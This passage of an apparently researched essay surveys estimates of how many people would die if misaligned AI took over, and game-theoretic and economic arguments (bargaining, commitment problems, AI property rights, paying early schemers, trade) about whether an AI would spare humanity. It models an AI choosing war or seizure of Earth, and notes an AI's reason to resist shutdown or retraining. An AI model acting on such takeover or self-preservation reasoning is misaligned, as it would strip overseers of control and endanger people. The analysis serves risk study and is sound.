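In September 2025, Greenblatt estimated that if misaligned AIs took over, about 50 percent of people would die on average, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25 percent.

- **A slight reason to spare people:** He thought this was about 85 percent likely, with a 20 percent chance that it would fail for reasons such as impatience or a race. That leaves 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70 percent.
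- **Stronger reasons:** He gave a 30 percent chance that the AI would care enough to spend more than a thousandth of its resources on people. This reduces the chance of failure to about 15 percent. Some AIs might also not want to expand quickly. After these adjustments, the chance that industry kills a large fraction of humanity is about 25 percent, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.
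- **The takeover itself:** If industry does not cause extinction, the takeover kills about 25 percent of people on average, with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone.
- **A wish to kill people:** This adds an 8 percent chance of many deaths and a 4 percent chance of extinction.

If the three ways of going extinct were independent, humanity's chance of avoiding all of them would be 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96, or 78 percent. That leaves a 22 percent chance of extinction, which Greenblatt rounds to 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die, so the expected share of people who die is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51 percent.

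Most of the optimism in this calculation comes from Greenblatt's 85 percent. The commenter with the points for stars put the chance that an AI would care even a little, including every kind of trade, at no more than 10 to 15 percent. If we use that number and keep Greenblatt's other assumptions, the chance that industry kills a large fraction of humanity rises from about 25 percent to about 90 percent. Greenblatt became less optimistic in the discussion of his post, where he put the chance that industry kills more than half of humanity at about 35 percent.

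Other people's estimates vary widely. In his 2023 comment, Christiano estimated about a 50 percent chance that a takeover would kill billions of people. Another of Soares's readers first estimated a 50 percent chance that it would kill more than 99 percent of humanity, and later lowered this to 20 percent.

One person who replied to Greenblatt expected a sharper split between survival and extinction. They argued that people would fight back if they saw that industry was about to make Earth unlivable, and that an AI willing to kill billions of them would have little reason to leave the rest alive. They expected a takeover to kill about 89 percent of people on average. Yudkowsky and Soares go further. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. They compare the book's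 title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison, and say that neither is meant to express complete certainty.

| Who | Estimate if misaligned AI takes over |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2025 | About 50 percent of people die on average; 25 percent chance of extinction |
| Christiano, 2023 | About 50 percent chance that billions die |
| Soares's reader, first estimate | 50 percent chance that more than 99 percent die; 33 percent chance of extinction |
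| Soares's reader, revised | 40 percent chance that more than half die; 20 percent chance that more than 99 percent die |
| Reply to Greenblatt | About 89 percent of people die on average |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Extinction overwhelmingly likely |

These numbers are judgments, because nobody has observed an AI takeover and the most important inputs are guesses about the motives of minds that don't exist yet. Greenblatt describes his post as low-effort notes on a very speculative subject.

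The estimates also leave out much of what people might fear, such as survivors spending the rest of history in shelters with no say over anything outside them. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an informal survey from December 2025, about 80 percent of the 21 people who answered a question about what "doom" means did not count humanity's loss of power as doom. Someone who uses the word this way could give a low probability of doom and still think an AI takeover is likely.

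Christiano and Greenblatt say that the exact death toll makes little difference to how seriously they take the risk. Christiano finds the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10, 50 or 90 percent. In the same discussion, Carl Shulman argued that the number still matters for what experts tell the public, because most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies.

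## Could humans and an AI agree to divide Earth and space?

An AI might also leave Earth to humans because it had agreed to, in return for everything else. Even an AI that did not care about humans could make such a deal if it expected to get more from it than from a fight. Political scientists similarly now treat war as a failure of bargaining, as Lake and Wan (2025) describe in *Paradigm Shift*. War destroys things that both sides want, so some division should leave both better off than fighting would. The puzzle is why the two sides sometimes fail to agree on a division, or fail to keep to it.

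### Payoffs for fighting and for dividing

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applied this theory to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). In the standard model, two sides compete for a pot of resources worth 1. If one side has a chance *p* of winning a war that destroys a share *d* of the pot, it can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting, and its opponent can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These add up to 1 − *d*, so a deal leaves an extra *d* for the two sides to share.

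Dividing Earth and space could offer more than that, because humans and an AI may want different parts. Suppose each side scores outcomes out of 100, with 100 for owning everything undamaged. Humans care mostly about their home, so they give Earth 90 points and the rest of the solar system 10. The AI has a linear goal and values material equally wherever it is. Earth has about 0.2 percent of the material orbiting the Sun, so the AI gives it 0.2 points and the rest 99.8. A war would destroy a tenth of everything, and each side has an even chance of winning it.

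| Outcome | AI's score | Humans' score |
|---|---|---|
| Only Earth exists, and they fight | 45 | 45 |
| Only Earth exists, and they split it equally | 50 | 50 |
| Earth and space exist, and they fight | 45 | 45 |
| Humans keep Earth, and the AI takes the rest | 99.8 | 90 |

A deal to divide only Earth gains each side 5 points, while a deal that includes space gains humans 45 points and the AI almost 55.

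Abundance has this effect only because humans in the example want little beyond Earth. If they valued space as the AI does, Earth would be worth 0.2 points to them too, and they would insist on about half of everything. Some people do want space, as SpaceX's ambitions show.

### An AI that expects to win

The AI gains less from an agreement as its chance of winning a war rises. Its losses in that war would probably also fall, because a much stronger side can win quickly.

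| AI's chance of winning | Share that war destroys | AI's score from fighting | AI's gain from dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 10 percent | 45 | 54.8 |
| 90 percent | 5 percent | 85.5 | 14.3 |
| 99 percent | 1 percent | 98.0 | 1.8 |
| 99.9 percent | 0.1 percent | 99.80 | −0.02 |
| 99.99 percent | 0.01 percent | 99.98 | −0.2 |

The AI prefers to fight once its chance of losing plus the share of resources destroyed in the fight is less than Earth's share, about 0.2 percent. Goldstein therefore limits his analysis to AIs of roughly human-level power, remarking that models of conflict don't help us understand people who step on anthills.

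The best argument for expecting even a very powerful AI to bargain is that the more it could gain from space, the more cautious it would be about risking a war. Suppose sparing Earth delayed its expansion by a month, which would lose it one part in 60 billion of the reachable universe. The AI would then prefer a deal unless its chance of losing a war was below about one in 60 billion.

But dividing Earth and space has risks for the AI too, since the humans it spares might break the agreement or build a rival AI. When Earth holds only a tiny share of the resources, the AI's decision depends almost entirely on which option is safer. This is true whether space holds a billion galaxies or a trillion.

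### A promise that has to outlast human strength

Humans would have the most bargaining power early on, when an AI might still lose a war, but they would need the AI to keep the agreement later, when it could take Earth with almost no risk.

Suppose the AI now has a 30 percent chance of winning. Humans can expect 63 points (0.7 × 0.9 × 100) from fighting at once. A deal that leaves them Earth is worth 90 points if the AI keeps it and nothing if the AI breaks it. Humans therefore do better by fighting unless they think the AI is at least 70 percent likely to keep the deal. They might attack even though both sides would prefer a deal that held. An AI that expected this might attack first.

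Goldstein calls this a commitment problem and thinks it is especially likely between humans and AI. He compares it to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to prevent a shift in power. Sudden shifts are the most dangerous, because the two sides may be able to keep renegotiating when power shifts gradually. An AI's abilities could jump between one version and the next.

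He adds that some deals are unstable because the thing being divided is a source of power. His example is the Golan Heights, high ground that gives a decisive advantage to whoever holds it. Space is a far more extreme case, because giving the AI nearly all the energy and material in the solar system would also give it the means to take the rest.

Goldstein's proposals include giving AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that any conflict would center on its borders. He draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that enemies more easily respect a conspicuous boundary, such as a shoreline, than an arbitrary line. The top of the atmosphere would be at least as conspicuous. But an AI could block Earth's sunlight without crossing that boundary, so an agreement would have to cover sunlight as well as territory.

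Goldstein also proposes capping how capable AIs can become. A cap might keep humans strong enough to enforce a deal, but only by preventing anyone from building the superintelligence that the departure argument is about.

### Property rights and payments

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) look for a solution in ordinary private law. Under current law, an AI company can shut down or retrain an AI whose goals it dislikes, which gives the AI a reason to resist and the company a reason to act first. They argue that this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, although both would prefer peace to conflict.

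"AI Rights for Human Safety" argues that a contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other wouldn't help, because after a breach there would be "no one left in the aftermath to sue". An agreement to divide Earth and space has the same defect. The paper proposes giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, so the two sides can make billions of small trades. Humans might trade computing power for a cure for a cancer, for example. Courts can enforce deals of that size, and the prospect of more such deals makes peace worth more than victory. AIs with property would also have something to lose, so the threat of punishment could deter them.

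*The case for AI property rights* argues that AIs might respect human property even after human labor became worthless. The essay points out that the other 49 US states could easily seize Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of wealth. They don't, mainly because everyone else would then worry about being next. AIs that robbed humans would similarly endanger their own property.

This protection requires many AIs that don't fully trust each other. The essay concedes that it would fail if one AI dominated, if AIs could coordinate almost perfectly, or if they settled on a rule that only AIs can own things. The essay's own historical example also shows that the argument may offer the weaker side little comfort. The United States broke its treaties with the Cherokee and took their land, even though, according to the essay, doing so made other tribes less willing to negotiate and prolonged costly wars.

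Most recent work on deals with AIs tries to avoid the problem by making the deals while the AIs are weak. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) considers a misaligned AI with less than about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. It can expect stronger AIs to replace it, and they may not share its goals. Humans could offer to pay it for revealing its misalignment or helping to make its successors safe. A foundation with trustees who represent the AI's interests could hold the money until people could check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The AI would then benefit from humans staying in control, since they would be paying it.

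Training could make AIs accept smaller payments. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) calculates that an AI that values resources linearly and has a 50 percent chance of taking over would cooperate only if offered more than half the universe. *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AIs to have steeply diminishing returns from resources. In its main example, such an AI believes that a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of success and that humans have a 51 percent chance of paying what they promise. An offer of $394 is enough for it to cooperate. But if the AI thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than humans are to pay, no offer is enough.

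In these schemes, humans also have to make promises that an AI can believe. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* lists several difficulties:

- An AI company has no authority to promise resources that belong to humanity's distant future.
- An AI isn't a legal person, so people could take back its money once they had its help.
- Developers can train false beliefs into an AI, which makes it hard for the AI to tell a real offer from a test.

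The post recommends starting with deals that both sides can complete and check soon, which rules out promising anyone the asteroid belt.

People have at least begun to keep small promises to AI models. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish, who works on AI welfare at Anthropic, gave Claude 3 Opus the option of objecting to tasks rather than deceiving them. Some offers included a donation to causes it chose. Claude accepted more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But offering money had no more effect than offering to pass Claude's objections to Fish.

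These proposals might prevent a takeover, which would make a treaty over Earth unnecessary, but they offer little help with enforcing a treaty after a takeover. Redwood Research acknowledges that a powerful AI that always wants more would probably ignore the offer and try to take over.

### Would trade protect humans?

Even if nobody could enforce the agreement, the AI might honor it to keep trading with humans. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this principle with two imaginary countries in *The Sun is big*.

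| Hours of work needed | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hotdogs | 6 | 10 |
| 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| 30 hotdogs and 30 buns, without trade | 26 | 50 |
| The same, with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both products faster than Sylvania but has a bigger lead in buns. With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, while Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs. Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 hotdogs, so both countries end up with 30 of each. Trade saves Freedonia one hour and Sylvania five. By the law of comparative advantage, each side gains by concentrating on the product it gives up least to make.

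Yudkowsky accepts the law but denies that it would protect humans. The law shows that trading is better than not trading when Sylvania keeps its land. Freedonia saves one hour of work by trading. If seizing Sylvania's fields would save two hours, Freedonia would do better to seize them, as long as the war took less than one hour. Yudkowsky observes that Europeans did not always find Native Americans' labor more profitable than their land, and that horses could still work after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than their hay.

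For human labor to be worth the sunlight needed to feed people, one person would have to produce more than all the AI workers that the same sunlight could power. If crops turn 1 percent of sunlight into food, feeding one person takes roughly 10 kilowatts of sunlight. Solar panels that converted a fifth of that sunlight would supply about 2 kilowatts of electricity, enough to run two AI workers on today's chips, at a kilowatt each, or a hundred on chips as efficient as the human brain, at 20 watts each.

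Salib and Goldstein reply that AI labor could become so valuable that AIs would leave less valuable tasks to people. This is plausible while chips and robots are scarce, because an AI without enough equipment can't put all the sunlight to better use. But an AI that can build more equipment and copy itself will eventually be limited by energy and material, which people also consume. Trade is therefore likely to protect humans best in the early years.

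In the comments on *AI rights for human safety*, a LessWrong post about a paper, a reader asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that this depends partly on whether humans keep an advantage in producing something. They might keep one in work that people prefer other people to do, such as nursing or live music, but this would support trade with an AI only if the AI wanted those services.

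Leaving Earth would weaken trade further. An AI that had moved its industry to the asteroids would have little use for most of what people make, so it would lose little by ending the relationship.

### Thompson's self-interested ruler

Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, makes the opposing case in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026, first posted in 2025). He assumes an AI that gives human welfare no weight and wants resources that humans own, such as zinc for making paperclips. He then removes humanity's defenses one at a time.

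If humans can punish theft, an AI that wants their zinc buys it. If they can't, but several AIs rule different areas, people can move their production to the area whose AI takes the least. An AI with no rivals has what Thompson, following the economist Mancur Olson, calls an "encompassing interest" in what people produce. If it takes everything, people stop making much zinc, so it gets more by taxing them.

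Suppose it could take 100 tonnes this year by stealing everything and 10 tonnes in each later year, or collect 40 tonnes every year as a tax. Let *δ* be how much it values next year's zinc compared with this year's. Thompson's formula implies that it will choose the tax if

*δ* ≥ (100 − 40) / (100 − 10) ≈ 0.67.

An AI with *δ* = 0.95 would value the tax at 800 tonnes and theft at 290. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it has no natural lifespan.

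Thompson's bleakest case is an AI that has only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing only what they need to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. The AI may then pay in advance for the zinc it wants. He adapted this from research on bandits in precolonial west central Africa, whose victims used the same tactic.

This argument shows that power and indifference don't automatically lead to destruction. But it assumes that the AI gets less zinc after it has robbed people, which is true only if it needs people to produce the zinc. Suppose it could replace them with machines that delivered 50 tonnes a year. Stealing everything and then using the machines would be worth 1,050 tonnes (100 + 50 × 0.95 / 0.05), compared with 800 for the tax. The AI's patience would then be bad for humans, because a patient AI would be more willing to invest in the machines.

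Thompson answers that the AI's attention would be worth more on problems such as interstellar engineering, so it would leave the zinc to humans. This answer has the same problem as Salib and Goldstein's reply, since the AI could build more machines to do both.

He also considers a self-sufficient AI, his closest case to an AI that has left for space. He agrees that it might harm humans through side effects such as pollution, and suggests that they could bribe it to stop. He doesn't explain what people could offer an AI that needs nothing from them.

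### Two economies that want different things

*Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium* predicts that humans and AI would separate because they would have little left to compete for. In its scenario, money, talent and computing power would flow toward AI at first. The AI economy would then become too fast and complicated for people to take part in, and AIs would come to want things that humans don't understand, which the post gives joke names such as "hyperwaffles". The human economy would return to crafts, farming, care and art.

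On this view, the greatest danger is trying to keep the AI inside the human economy, because that would force humans and the AI to compete for the same resources. The author recommends non-interference agreements and supply chains that can provide essentials without AI.

The argument is weakest where it moves from wanting different products to needing different resources. The post compares hyperwaffles to blockchain mining, the computing work behind Bitcoin, which would have baffled a medieval peasant. But blockchain mining runs on ordinary electricity, which a river can generate, so a peasant with a watermill would have had good reason to worry about a miner who wanted the same river. A reader similarly objected that pursuing more sophisticated aims has historically led people to do more farming and strip-mining. The author agreed, but replied that many organisms survive even intensive farming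 and that humans should aim to be as adaptable.

The author also concedes that the transition "would be extremely dangerous", which weakens the argument even more. A young AI would depend on the same power stations, mines and chip plants as people do, and would not yet have the exotic technology that is supposed to make it want something else. The author writes that nothing guarantees humanity will get through this period, and wants people to prepare by working out how to negotiate with the AI. But this raises the commitment problem again, because humans would have to reach an agreement during the transition and rely on the AI to keep it long after they had lost the power to enforce it.
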